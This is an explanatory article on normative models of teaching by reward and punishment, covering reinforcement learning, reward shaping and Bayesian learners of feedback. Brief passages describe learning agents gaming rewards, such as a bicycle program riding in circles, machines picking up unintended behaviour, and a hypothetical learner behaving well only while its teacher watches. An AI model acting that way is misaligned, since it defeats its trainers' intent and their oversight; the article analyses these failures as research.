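# Normative models of teaching and learning with evaluative feedback

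## What does a model of teaching by reward and punishment have to specify?

Evaluative feedback is a reward, punishment or silence that someone gives in response to a learner's action to change what the learner does later. For example, a parent praises a child for sharing a toy, an owner scolds a dog for digging, or a person training a robot presses a button for "good". Normative models specify what feedback the teacher should give and how the learner should interpret it, given each one's goals and information. These models come from cognitive science and from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards.

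*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) counts a pleasant or painful experience as feedback only if one social agent causes it in another, in a manner designed to make the other learn. The prick of a thorn fails this test because no social agent causes it. The laughter of schoolchildren when a classmate passes wind also fails, because nobody is trying to teach him anything, though he may well enjoy the laugh.

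### A dog, a path and a house

Fido's owner wants him to walk to the house along a path and stay out of the flowerbeds. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) represents this task as a three-by-three grid of tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and the four tiles towards the bottom right are flowerbeds. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

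Each tile is a *state*, and each step onto a neighbouring tile is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, so unlike a route, it also covers what Fido should do if he ends up among the tulips. Even this yard has 22 combinations of state and action, leaving out the house, where the walk ends. Choosing one action for each state gives 2,592 possible policies. The policy the owner has in mind is the *target policy*, written π⋆.

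A *reward* is how good or bad a single experience is, as a number. *Value* is the total reward that an agent can expect from an action once it counts everything that follows. Most models shrink later rewards by a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step away counts for γ times its size, a reward two steps away for γ², and so on. Suppose the owner gives Fido +1 for entering the house, −1 for entering a garden tile and nothing otherwise, and let γ be 0.9. The last step of the route is then worth 1, the step before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the first step 0.729, although the first three steps earn nothing themselves. In symbols, the value Q of taking action a in state s is

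Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of landing in state s′, the sum runs over all the states s′ where the agent might land, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there.

The equation makes the values of actions depend on one another, whereas rewards can vary independently. *Social is special* gives the example of a lactose-intolerant person who enjoys mint ice cream and then feels sick. There is nothing incoherent about a pleasant reward followed by an unpleasant one. But it is incoherent to place a high value on opening a jar of honey and a low value on reaching into it if there is no other way to get the honey out. So a learner who finds out the value of one action can infer something about the actions that follow.

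A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount rate. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Solving the process means finding a policy that maximizes discounted reward.

Real agents rarely maximise value strictly, so many models use *soft maximisation*, or softmax, instead. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) gives the usual form, in which the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. At the start tile, stepping up is worth 0.729 to Fido. Stepping right into the garden is worth about −0.41, because it brings a scolding and delays his arrival at the house by two steps. Softmax then has him step up about 76% of the time. If the modeller multiplies all values by 5 before taking exponentials, the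 figure rises to 99.7%. The multiplier controls how reliably the agent picks the better option, and the same formula can describe a slightly careless learner or teacher.

The last tool is *Bayes' rule*, which specifies how much evidence should shift a belief. The updated probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose Fido thinks his owner is equally likely to want him to follow the path or go straight through the garden. He steps up, along the path, and gets a biscuit. If he assumes that a biscuit follows 80% of the steps she wants and 20% of the others, the probability of the path policy rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Those two percentages are his *feedback model*, his assumption about how likely each kind of feedback is, given his action and her target.

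### The exchange between teacher and learner

With these pieces in place one can write down the whole interaction. Ho and colleagues treat it as a modified Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one decision-maker. Owner and dog share a set of states. On each turn the learner takes an action, the teacher answers with a number f between −1 and +1, and the learner moves to a new state. Negative numbers are punishments and positive numbers rewards, so that praise might be +0.5 and an electric shock −1. After t turns the two have a common history,

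hₜ = (s₀, a₀, f₀, s₁, a₁, f₁, …, sₜ, aₜ, fₜ).

A *learning strategy* takes the history so far and returns a policy, which describes how Fido will now behave. A *teaching strategy* takes the same history and returns a rule for the feedback the owner will give for any action Fido might take next. Because the rule depends on the history, she can change it as he improves. She might stop rewarding steps he already takes reliably, or raise the penalty for a mistake he keeps making.

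The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Fido's moves always succeed and his policy contains no randomness. His only rewards come from his owner, although a real dog might also enjoy walking in the flowerbeds. The owner loses nothing by rewarding or punishing him. Ho, whose thesis *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* has an earlier version of the same set-up, adds that the teacher is in effect omniscient and has no location in the yard, so she sees every step and can always respond. Most of these simplifications look easy to relax, but randomness may be an exception. As Ho notes, the interaction depends on recognising the intention behind an act as well as its consequence, and noise could obscure the intention in unexpected ways.

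The notation also simplifies the problem by assigning each fₜ to one state and one action, so the learner always knows which action the feedback is for. Real learners can be unsure. A pigeon that gets food after walking towards a hopper may also have flapped its wings three seconds earlier, and early learning theorists found that their animals kept repeating useless movements that had happened to come before a reward. The turn-taking format rules out this ambiguity by assumption, which is reasonable in a slow game played on nine tiles but less reasonable for everyday training at home.

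### What counts as teaching well

Any pair of strategies produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂, ..., one for each turn. Ho describes teaching as steering the learner through the space of possible policies until it settles on the desired one. The 2019 paper adds that a teaching strategy is better when the learner acquires more of the target policy earlier. For the paper's one theorem, Ho and colleagues use a weaker test, under which a strategy is effective if the learner's policy eventually converges to the target.

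"More" and "earlier" can conflict. One owner may have Fido taking three of the four steps correctly on the second day but never get him through the door, while another sees no progress for a week and then gets all four steps at once. A modeller who wants a single ranking needs a way to combine the two criteria. The simplest is probably to calculate, on every turn, the share of states in which the learner's policy agrees with π⋆, and to add up those shares with some discount for delay. The modeller still has to decide whether a mistake on the path matters as much as one in a corner of the garden that Fido never visits.

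Whether feedback meets these standards depends on how the learner interprets it. If the owner rewards Fido only for entering the house and scolds him for every garden tile he steps on, a *reward-maximising learner*, which treats feedback as a quantity to maximise, will learn the path, as the values above show. An *action-signalling learner* instead treats feedback as evidence of whether an action matches the target policy. Suppose Fido learns this way and infers nothing from silence. At the top left corner he can go right towards the house or back down, and his owner is silent either way, so the same feedback gives him no grounds for preferring one to the other.

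Suppose the owner instead gives a biscuit for every correct step and a scolding for every wrong one. The action-signalling learner can now work out the whole target policy, while the reward-maximising learner may discover that it gets more biscuits by circling back than by going indoors. Whether either owner teaches well therefore depends on how the dog learns, so a model of teaching has to specify a model of learning before anyone can use it to recommend a teaching method. The learning model can also depend on the teacher, since the action-signalling learner needs a feedback model, which is an assumption about how the teacher gives feedback.

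A normative model, in the fairly narrow sense used here, is what cognitive scientists call a *computational-level* theory, a term from the vision researcher David Marr. Such a theory specifies what problem an agent faces and what would solve it, but leaves open which mental steps produce the solution. Reinforcement learning provides a theory of this kind for ordinary rewards. The problem is an environment with certain rewards in it, and the solution is a set of values that guides the agent to as much reward as possible. A normative model of feedback does the same for two agents. The teacher has to move a learner of a given type to π⋆, and the learner has to recover π⋆ from the answers of a teacher of a given type.

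A normative model does not describe what people do, so people who behave differently do not refute it. Ho and colleagues say that their two learners are not models of the humans who did the teaching in their experiments. A normative model can still fail by solving a problem that no actual teacher has. If it requires more foresight than any parent has, for example, it is a poor basis for advice to parents, even if the mathematics is right. In a doctoral thesis on the wider family of rational models of pedagogy, Stanciu concludes that they can be useful computational-level descriptions in some limited domains, but are unlikely to match flexible, improvised teaching closely unless modellers build in teachers' limitations.

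### How feedback differs from showing and telling

Teachers have means other than reward and punishment, and most of these look more efficient. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, study teachers who know a concept and choose examples of it for learners who don't. Such a teacher can search everything she knows for the most informative example. Teachers can also demonstrate the task, give an instruction that names the next action, or give a correction that names the action the learner should have taken. Najar and Chetouani classify such signals partly by time, with guidance referring to future actions and feedback to past ones.

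A teacher using evaluative feedback can only grade what the learner has already done, not point out a better action. If Fido never turns right at the top left corner, his owner never gets to praise him for it. What she can teach him therefore depends on what he tries, which depends on how she responded to his earlier actions.

The teacher also has few signals to choose from. Najar and Chetouani list the forms of feedback that researchers have used: a number between −1 and 1, a choice of −1 or 1, a word of praise with no negative counterpart, or a label of "correct" or "wrong". A continuous scale could carry a lot of information, but only if teacher and learner agree on how 0.6 differs from 0.7, and people do not seem to use it that way. When Ho and colleagues gave participants a continuous slider, 79% of the responses fell within 0.05 of one of its five marked points (shock, scolding, nothing,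 praise and treats), though the marks themselves may have drawn people there.

Fido may learn more slowly from evaluative feedback than from a demonstration. A single demonstration of the route shows him the right action on all four path tiles. If his owner instead truthfully answers "correct" or "wrong" after each action, and he never repeats an action she has ruled out, he may need six answers to learn the right actions on those four tiles, and fourteen to learn the target policy for the whole yard. He also has to be standing on a tile to get an answer about it. But his owner only has to recognise a good step when she sees one, and need not be able to do the task herself or put it into words.

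### Where the models come from

The oldest ingredient is operant conditioning, the study of how animals learn to repeat actions that bring reward and avoid those that bring punishment. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to explain child-rearing with it. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues recount that this programme had some later successes, such as reinforcing altruistic behaviour, but that the field moved on to learning by observation and instruction. Nobody had explained why people still reward and punish one another.

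Bayesian models of social inference, in which an observer infers a person's goal from their actions, offered a different starting point. With feedback, by contrast, Ho and colleagues point out that the learner is the one who acts, and the teacher provides evidence about whether the actions were right. Theories of communication, especially the philosopher Paul Grice's, contributed the idea that speaker and listener rely on shared assumptions, such as that the speaker is trying to be truthful and relevant. If this idea is applied to reward and punishment, a teacher can choose feedback by predicting what the learner will conclude, and the learner can take that choice into account.

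This question became practically important with interactive machine learning, in which people train software or robots as they go. At first, engineers fed human praise and blame directly into reward-maximising algorithms. According to *Social is special*, the machines often unlearned their initial training or picked up behaviour that their trainers had not intended and failed to notice.

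## Why not simply maximise the teacher's rewards?

The simplest proposal is that a learner should maximise a teacher's feedback like any other reward. It needs no new learning mechanism, and some evidence supports it. Reward and punishment change the behaviour of animals from sea slugs to chimpanzees, and brain-imaging studies have found that people process facial expressions and material rewards in similar regions. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that maximising feedback is still the wrong way to learn from a teacher. The imaging results do not settle the question because, as Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2019, a learner could first work out what a smile means and then store the conclusion in the same form as any other reward.

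### Two distinctions

Suppose a father wants his daughter to share her toys. He praises her when she shares and scolds her when she hoards. If she treats his praise as a pleasant experience, sharing becomes valuable to her as a way of getting praise. Ho and colleagues call this *reward feedback*. With *value feedback*, she treats the praise as information about how good sharing is. Perhaps sharing leads to lasting friendships, which she would enjoy but cannot yet foresee. She raises her estimate of sharing's value directly, and the praise itself is not part of that value.

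The other distinction is whether the learner changes its values or its rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, experience changes only values, because evolution has already made honey pleasant and bee stings painful. In a *reward update*, the learner adopts one of the teacher's rewards. The daughter comes to enjoy fairness itself, even if it wins her no friends.

A learner on its own has no reason to adopt new rewards. It could only justify a new reward by the rewards it already has, and a new value would serve the same purpose while still adjusting if the environment changed. A teacher can give the learner a reason, because her rewards may be better than its own. In the 2017 paper's example, a child sees that the healthiest adults around her love avocados, and she would do well to acquire the taste.

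Reward feedback can be useful. Suppose a beehive is usually empty, but the bees sting badly when they are there. A child could visit it several times and learn nothing. If a parent scolds her mildly on the days without bees, each visit is a little unpleasant, and she learns how bad visiting the hive is on average sooner than she would alone. Problems arise when the teaching stops or when the task has several steps.

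### What a learner gains from value feedback

Teachers leave, and many also stop commenting once the learner has got the idea. This is a problem for a reward-maximising learner. One of the learners that Ho and colleagues programmed for their 2019 experiments keeps an estimate R of the feedback for each action and updates it by the rule

new R = (1 − α) × old R + α × f,

where f is the latest feedback and α is a learning rate. If α is 0.1, an action that used to earn +1 loses more than half its estimated reward after seven repetitions without a response. Psychologists call this extinction. A cleverer reward maximiser, which noticed when its teacher was present, would behave well in front of her and badly behind her back.

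Value feedback avoids this, according to Ho and colleagues, because the learner does not treat silence as feedback. They describe a toddler, Maria, whose mother encourages her to keep trying to open a box but then has to leave the room. Maria keeps trying and opens it. If an action never led to anything good, its value would eventually fade, but because of the learner's own experience. After a reward update, the action could keep its value without leading to anything good. The assumption about silence is less plausible when the teacher is still watching. If the father has praised every act of sharing for a month and then says nothing after one, his daughter might reasonably conclude that she did something wrong. The argument works best when the teacher has visibly left.

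Value feedback also lets a learner draw conclusions about later steps. In another of the paper's examples, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object that she knows is a butcher's knife. Climbing the chair, climbing the counter and playing with the object form a single plan, and values along a plan have to be consistent, so the child can infer from one scolding that all three actions are bad. A reward maximiser might get a similar result by associating the chair with the nearby counter, but association doesn't explain why the child wouldn't also avoid the fridge, which is nearby too.

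This example does not quite follow from the equation for Q, which counts only the *best* action available afterwards. The toddler could safely climb down again, so if he always chose the best action he would lose nothing by standing on the chair. His mother scolds him because she expects him to choose badly. Suppose he would go on to the knife eight times out of ten, playing with it is worth −10, and γ is 0.9. Climbing the chair is then worth 0.8 × 0.81 × (−10), or about −6.5. To infer the danger, the child has to understand that his mother is judging the chair by what he is likely to do next, and not just by whether it might tip over. Praise is easier to interpret, because a high value on opening a honey jar implies that at least one good action follows.

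The remaining gain is information about actions that the learner did not take. Suppose a teacher rewards only the best of 26 actions, A to Z, and punishes all the others. From one reward for A, the learner can infer that no other action is better. The learner can't infer this from reward feedback, because a dog that gets a biscuit for turning left might get more biscuits for turning right. But the inference is valid only if the teacher had the alternatives in mind when she chose her response. Ho and colleagues mention other rules that would support it, such as giving feedback in proportion to how similar an action is to the best one, as in the children's game of warmer and colder. An owner who praises Fido for any step that keeps him off the flowers follows no such rule, and Fido would draw false conclusions if he assumed that she did.

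A learner can have some of these gains without the others. If an action-signalling learner first treats every policy as equally likely, it learns nothing about the counter from a lesson about the chair, because each combination of the two remains as likely as before.

### Positive reward cycles

Reward maximisers can also go wrong while the teacher is still present and giving sensible feedback. If a trainer gives a pigeon food for each step towards a button, the pigeon can keep getting food by stepping away from the button and then towards it again. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not punishing it for riding away (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

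A shorter version of Fido's walk shows how large the temptation can be. Suppose he is two steps from the house, his owner gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, and γ is 0.9. If he walks straight in, he earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the walk is over. If he steps forward and back for ever, he earns 1 on the first step, nothing on the second, 0.81 on the third, nothing on the fourth, and so on. The total is

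1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

So a reward-maximising Fido never goes indoors. His owner can remove the cycle by punishing each backward step. If the punishment has size p, pacing earns (1 − 0.9p) / 0.19, which falls to 1.9, the same as going in, when p reaches 0.71. With any smaller punishment, pacing earns more. Alternatively, she can ignore backward steps, keep the +1 for entering the house, and cut the reward for the first step to about 0.21 or less. In experiments, human teachers have tended to leave such cycles in place.

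If Fido's discount rate were below about 0.62, later biscuits would count for too little to make the cycle worthwhile, and he would go straight in. This fits a finding by Knox and Stone, cited by Ho and colleagues, that people could train only those algorithms that maximised immediate rewards. But a learner that ignores future rewards also generalises poorly to later actions. Limiting the length of the walk doesn't help much either, because with four steps Fido can still go forward, back, forward and in, for a total of about 2.54.

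In an appendix, Ho and colleagues prove a general result about teachers whose feedback is *static*, meaning that the same action in the same state always gets the same response. They define a positive reward cycle as a sequence of states and actions that returns to its first state, departs from the target policy at least once, and earns the learner more than the target policy would from that state. If R stands for the learner's rewards from other sources and F for the teacher's feedback, the condition is

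Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + F(sₜ, aₜ)] > V(s₀),

where the sum runs over the steps in the sequence and V(s₀) is what the learner would earn from the first state by following the target policy. The theorem is that a static teaching strategy containing such a cycle is not effective for a reward-maximising learner.

By definition, a reward-maximising algorithm converges to a policy that earns the most reward from every state. If there is a positive reward cycle, the target policy does not earn the most from at least one state, so the learner converges to some other policy.

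The theorem follows mostly from the definition of an effective strategy. The proof never uses the fact that the sequence returns to its starting point, so any other profitable departure from the target policy would also make the strategy ineffective. The theorem is useful as a test that a researcher can apply to a real teacher's feedback, after making assumptions about the learner's discount rate, time horizon and other rewards. A loop that is profitable for a patient dog may not be for an impatient one, or for one who dislikes unnecessary walking. The test is also strict, because one profitable loop in a corner of the garden makes the strategy ineffective even if a trained Fido would never go there. The theorem does not cover a teacher who changes her feedback when she sees her dog pacing. Ho and colleagues call the extension to changing feedback conceptually similar, but leave it to other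 work.

### The reward maximiser's reply

A defender of reward maximisation can say that Fido's owner simply chose the wrong rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards one can add to a task without changing the best way to do it. Their method is *potential-based shaping*. The teacher gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might reflect how near the state is to the goal. When the learner moves from s to s′, she gives it

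F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole walk, the potentials of the states in between cancel out, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the learner does. Klassen gives the proof in terms of values. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q and rearranging gives the equation for Q in the task with the extra rewards. The value of every action in state s therefore changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

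Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, may lead the learner to a worse policy unless the teacher can make further assumptions about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result and shows that certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead to new states do not give the teacher any more freedom in choosing which rewards to add.

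In Fido's corridor, suitable potentials are 0 for the house, −1 for the tile before it and −1.9 for the start. Each forward step then earns +1 and each backward step −0.71, the same punishment as before. Individual steps in a loop can still earn positive rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but going round the loop no longer gives the learner an advantage.

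However, Fido now earns 1.9 whether he goes in or paces for ever. Potential-based rewards don't change the ranking of policies, so a dog with no reason of his own to go indoors remains indifferent. His owner has to add an incentive, such as a bone in the kitchen, and the potentials then help him find it sooner. Shaping is therefore a good way to teach a learner how to get something it already wants, but it cannot give the learner a new goal on its own.

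Shaping is also demanding for the teacher, who needs a potential for every state and has to respond to every step, including the wrong ones. Giving +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one would spare her the arithmetic, but this works only in the corridor and not in the full three-by-three yard. There Fido can go up, up and right along the path, down through two flowerbeds, and left out of the garden to where he began. Leaving the garden is correct, so each lap brings him four rewards and two punishments. With γ at 0.9, endless laps earn him about 4.09, compared with 3.44 for following the path to the house.

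She also has to know how much the learner discounts the future. Suppose she calculates the corridor rewards with γ at 0.9, but Fido's is 0.95. Pacing then earns him about 3.34 and going in only 1.95, so he will not go in for a bone worth less than about 1.46. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that where training sessions end matters too, because leftover potential can change which policy is best if the final states have different potentials. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a computer program can meet all these conditions, but object that the calculations are too demanding for a person who has to respond in real time.

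The choice of potentials raises a deeper question about what shaping is. Klassen notes that learning would be easiest if the teacher set each state's potential equal to its true value. The learner's total reward for an action, from the task and the teacher together, would then be

R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. At Fido's first tile, stepping up the path would earn 0 and stepping into the garden about −1.14. Even a dog who cared only about the next moment would choose correctly. These rewards grade each action against the best alternative, which is very close to what value feedback does.

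Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, similarly found that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Shaping of this kind therefore gives the learner value estimates a little at a time. It makes reward maximisation work, but only if the teacher can already estimate the values and convert them into rewards, and it would be easier for such a teacher to tell the learner the values.

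Another way to protect the learner is to fade out the teacher's rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that reduces the extra rewards during training so that they cannot affect the final policy. This makes bad advice harmless in the long run. But the learner ends up with a policy that is best under its own rewards, so the algorithm doesn't help a teacher with a different target policy.

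### What interpretation demands of the learner

Value feedback shifts work from the teacher to the learner. The learner has to recognise which pleasant and painful experiences are acts of teaching, and infer the teacher's values and goals from a few responses. For a reward update, it also has to be able to change what it enjoys. The learner can fail at any of these. A child, for example, may misjudge whether a parent is teaching or just in a bad mood. Ho and colleagues say that the benefits "do not come for free", but they don't estimate the drawbacks. In their comparison, they count the extra punishments that a shaping teacher has to give, but not the mistakes of a learner who misreads the teacher.

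They also call the evidence that people have these abilities circumstantial, because few studies have tested them with evaluative feedback. This is fair for the evidence on recognising teaching and inferring goals. In one study they cite, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what she had intended. In another, children copied an adult who switched on a light with her head, but only if her hands had been free. These children were clearly reasoning about goals. But they were watching someone else act, whereas a child who receives feedback has to work out what was right or wrong about her own action.

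Studies of praise by Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues discuss in their 2019 paper, come closer. Participants took praise as good news when they thought the teacher didn't know their ability, but took praise badly and criticism well when they thought the teacher did. A pure reward maximiser would not reverse its reaction like this. However, the participants were inferring the teacher's opinion of them, not a target policy.

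The evidence for reward updates does involve feedback. Cooke and colleagues gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable that they had disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, they still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. In another experiment, boys aged 8 to 11 learned from praise or scolding whether to donate their winnings to an anonymous child, and two weeks later they still acted on what they had learned. Ho and colleagues take such results as evidence that children adopt other people's rewards. The results do count against a learner that drops the behaviour as soon as the rewards stop. But the children may have eaten the vegetable for the stickers often enough to discover that they liked it, which would be ordinary learning from experience.

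Similar doubts apply to home studies in which four- and five-year-olds obeyed their mothers' rules when alone. This internalisation was associated with milder and less frequent feedback, which Ho and colleagues consider consistent with their account. But cooperative children may need less scolding. Operant conditioning also offers an explanation, since animals rewarded only occasionally usually persist longer once rewards stop than animals rewarded every time.

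Rewards can also make a learner enjoy an activity less. The research Ho and colleagues review suggests that this happens when people see a reward as an attempt to control them, but that a reward they see as information about their competence increases their motivation. This supports the general claim that interpretation matters, and it means that a teacher who offers a treat may make the activity less rewarding for the learner when she intended the opposite.

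### Why other animals rarely teach this way

Biologists once expected reward and punishment to be common among animals. Some predicted that animals would use them to enforce cooperation, and in 1992 Caro and Hauser predicted that parents would also "coach" their young by encouraging or punishing what they did. Convincing examples have been hard to find. Ho and colleagues conjecture that feedback is an inefficient way to teach unless learners can recognise the intention behind it, infer the teacher's values and adopt her preferences. Humans do this well and other animals less well, so natural selection would have done little to favour the method in other species.

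The paper reviews several possible exceptions. Adult meerkats give their pups dead or disabled scorpions, but this lets the pups practise safely and does not evaluate what they have done. An observer saw a high-ranking baboon eat poisoned fruit and then threaten younger animals that tried to eat it, which is suggestive but only an anecdote. Macaque mothers make a puckered face that seems to encourage infants to walk towards them, but infants who received this encouragement walked significantly more than the others in only one of the twelve weeks observed. The best example is the cowbird. When a female answers a male's song with a stroke of her wing, he sings that song more often, although this happens only in courtship.

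Ho and colleagues accept that coaching may just be hard to detect in the wild. Raihani and colleagues suggest instead that animals rarely punish cheating because they lack the language to explain what the punishment is for. Ho and colleagues answer that people can often infer the reason without words, and that animals' lack of language may be another symptom of a limited ability to reason about intentions. The field evidence fits both explanations.

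The models suggest a more serious objection. Ho and colleagues note that when there is only a single action to learn, reward-maximising and action-signalling learners respond to feedback in the same way. Eating a poisonous fruit and cheating a partner are both close to single actions, and animals can learn from pain. A baboon with no understanding of intentions should therefore be able to attack another a few times and teach it to leave a fruit alone. The conjecture may explain why animals don't coach one another through long sequences of actions, but not why they so rarely punish a single bad one. This may be partly because the lesson would fade unless the teacher kept punishing, and partly because the victim cannot tell which of its actions provoked the attack.

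Dogs, unlike wolves, are sensitive to human signals of communicative intent such as eye contact. This suggests that a species can acquire some of what a learner needs without becoming a teacher.

### Letting a teacher rewrite one's rewards

A reward update is riskier for the learner than value feedback. If the father is wrong that sharing leads to friendship, his daughter will eventually notice that no friends have appeared and will value sharing less. But if she has come to enjoy sharing for itself, she has no reason to stop when it doesn't bring friends. Ho and colleagues raise a similar worry that a learner free to redefine its own rewards might lose the connection between what it enjoys and what helps it survive and reproduce.

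They answer that the learner should be selective. It could copy the tastes of people who are visibly healthy or successful, or be born inclined to trust its parents. Its new tastes might also benefit it socially, since people are more likely to trust someone who enjoys sharing than someone who shares for gain. These are reasonable safeguards, but successful people also have tastes that contributed nothing to their success. Many people learn from others to enjoy the burn of chilli peppers, a preference that experimenters have found extremely difficult to produce in rats. Teachers also don't always have the learner's interests at heart. The same paper observes that people use reward and punishment to shape others' behaviour for the benefit of themselves, their relatives and their allies.

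Even with an honest teacher, the learner may adopt the wrong reward. The daughter could work out exactly what her father wants her to do and still not know whether he values sharing for itself or for the friendships it brings. Some uncertainty of this kind is harmless, because Ng and colleagues proved that two sets of rewards that differ only by a potential lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. But valuing sharing and valuing friendship lead to the same behaviour only where sharing makes friends. They lead to different behaviour towards a stranger she will never meet again, and she cannot tell from her father's praise in the playroom which one he values.

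## What should a learner conclude from praise, punishment or silence?

The daughter needs a feedback model to work out from her father's praise what he wants her to do. In the simplest model, he follows a fixed rule, such as praising right actions and scolding wrong ones, without considering what she will infer. A learner that uses this model is called a *literal learner*.

### How much one biscuit proves

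The action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues programmed in 2019 is a literal learner. It starts with a prior probability P(π⋆) for every policy the teacher might have in mind, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(π⋆ | hₜ) ∝ P(π⋆) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π⋆).

The product runs over all the responses so far. The factors come from the learner's feedback model, a pair of S-shaped (sigmoid) curves:

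p(f | right action) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kf))

p(f | wrong action) = 1 / (1 + e^(kf))

Here f is the feedback, from −1 to +1, and the slope k controls how sharply the teacher distinguishes right from wrong actions. Ho and colleagues set k to 2. A reward of +1 then has a value of 0.88 on the curve for right actions and 0.12 on the curve for wrong ones, so it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one.

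Suppose Fido has four possible actions on some tile and no idea which is right, so each has a probability of 0.25. He steps up and gets a biscuit, worth +1. The probability that up is right becomes

(0.25 × 0.88) / (0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.12) ≈ 0.71.

A second biscuit for the same step raises the probability that the step is right to 0.95. If the first biscuit had been a shock of −1 instead, that probability would have fallen to 0.04, and the probability of each of the other three actions would have risen to 0.32. Feedback of 0 is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

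To choose an action in state s, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each action there, and takes the action with the highest sum:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Σ P(π⋆ | hₜ), summing over the policies with π⋆(s) = a.

If every policy was equally likely at the start, the probability that action a is right in state s is proportional to e^(kS), where S is the total feedback a has received in s. This is the softmax formula with total feedback in place of value. So the learner only needs to keep a running total for each action in each state and choose the action with the highest total.

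A reward maximiser that cares only about the next moment also compares the feedback for each action, and in his thesis Ho treats it as equivalent to the action-signalling learner. But the two differ if the reward maximiser averages feedback, because the action-signalling learner adds it up. Ten biscuits for a step give the averaging learner the same estimate as one, while the action-signalling learner counts each biscuit as separate evidence that the step is correct. Counting them separately is reasonable if the teacher's mistakes are independent. If she has misread the map and rewards the same wrong step every time, the action-signalling learner soon becomes almost certain that the step is correct.

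Stronger feedback is stronger evidence. Praise worth +0.5 multiplies the odds by e, so praising an action twice gives as much evidence as one biscuit. The learner concludes that an action that earned a biscuit is more likely to be the right one than an action that earned praise, not that it was *better*. This discards some information, because a teacher might want to convey that the second-best route is nearly as good as the best. But teachers may also shout for reasons unrelated to the action, such as frustration after a string of mistakes.

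The slope also lets the learner handle contradictory feedback. In Ho's earlier version of the model, a teacher never rewards a wrong action or punishes a right one. If Fido's owner praises him once for going right from the top left corner and once for going down from it, no policy fits both responses. Every policy has a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule cannot give an answer. With the sigmoid model, Fido would consider right and down equally likely to be correct until he had more evidence.

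### When silence is evidence

Both of these models treat silence as uninformative. But many dog trainers give plenty of treats and hardly ever punish, and a dog that gets no treat from such a trainer has good reason to think it made a mistake. If a trainer only ever scolds, silence suggests that the dog did the right thing.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this observation, called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). Loftin, Peng and colleagues give a fuller account in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015). In their main task, a dog stands in the middle of a field and rats approach one at a time from twelve points around the edge. The trainer wants the dog to run towards each rat. The dog's actions don't affect where the next rat appears,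 so this is a *contextual bandit*, a task with many situations but no sequences.

In the SABL feedback model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. She then decides whether to respond. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes. This produces the following probabilities.

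| Response | Probability if the action was right | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Dividing the first probability in the first row by the second cancels the silence rate and leaves (1 − ε)/ε. The silence rate also cancels for punishment. The learner's interpretation of an explicit response therefore depends on the trainer's error rate, but not on how often the learner believes she stays silent. With ε at 0.05, one reward raises a belief of 0.25 to 0.86. The sigmoid learner with a slope of 2 draws the same conclusion from a reward as a SABL learner with ε at about 0.12.

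The habits matter only in the last row. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely either way and the learner ignores it, as in the model of Ho and colleagues. Now suppose that Fido's owner is silent after 10% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones. He steps up, with a belief of 0.25 that this is right, and nothing happens. His belief becomes

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.6) ≈ 0.05.

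Silence from this owner counts against an action nearly as strongly as an electric shock did for the sigmoid learner. If her habits were reversed, so that she stayed silent after 60% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones, silence would raise his belief that the action was right to 0.67.

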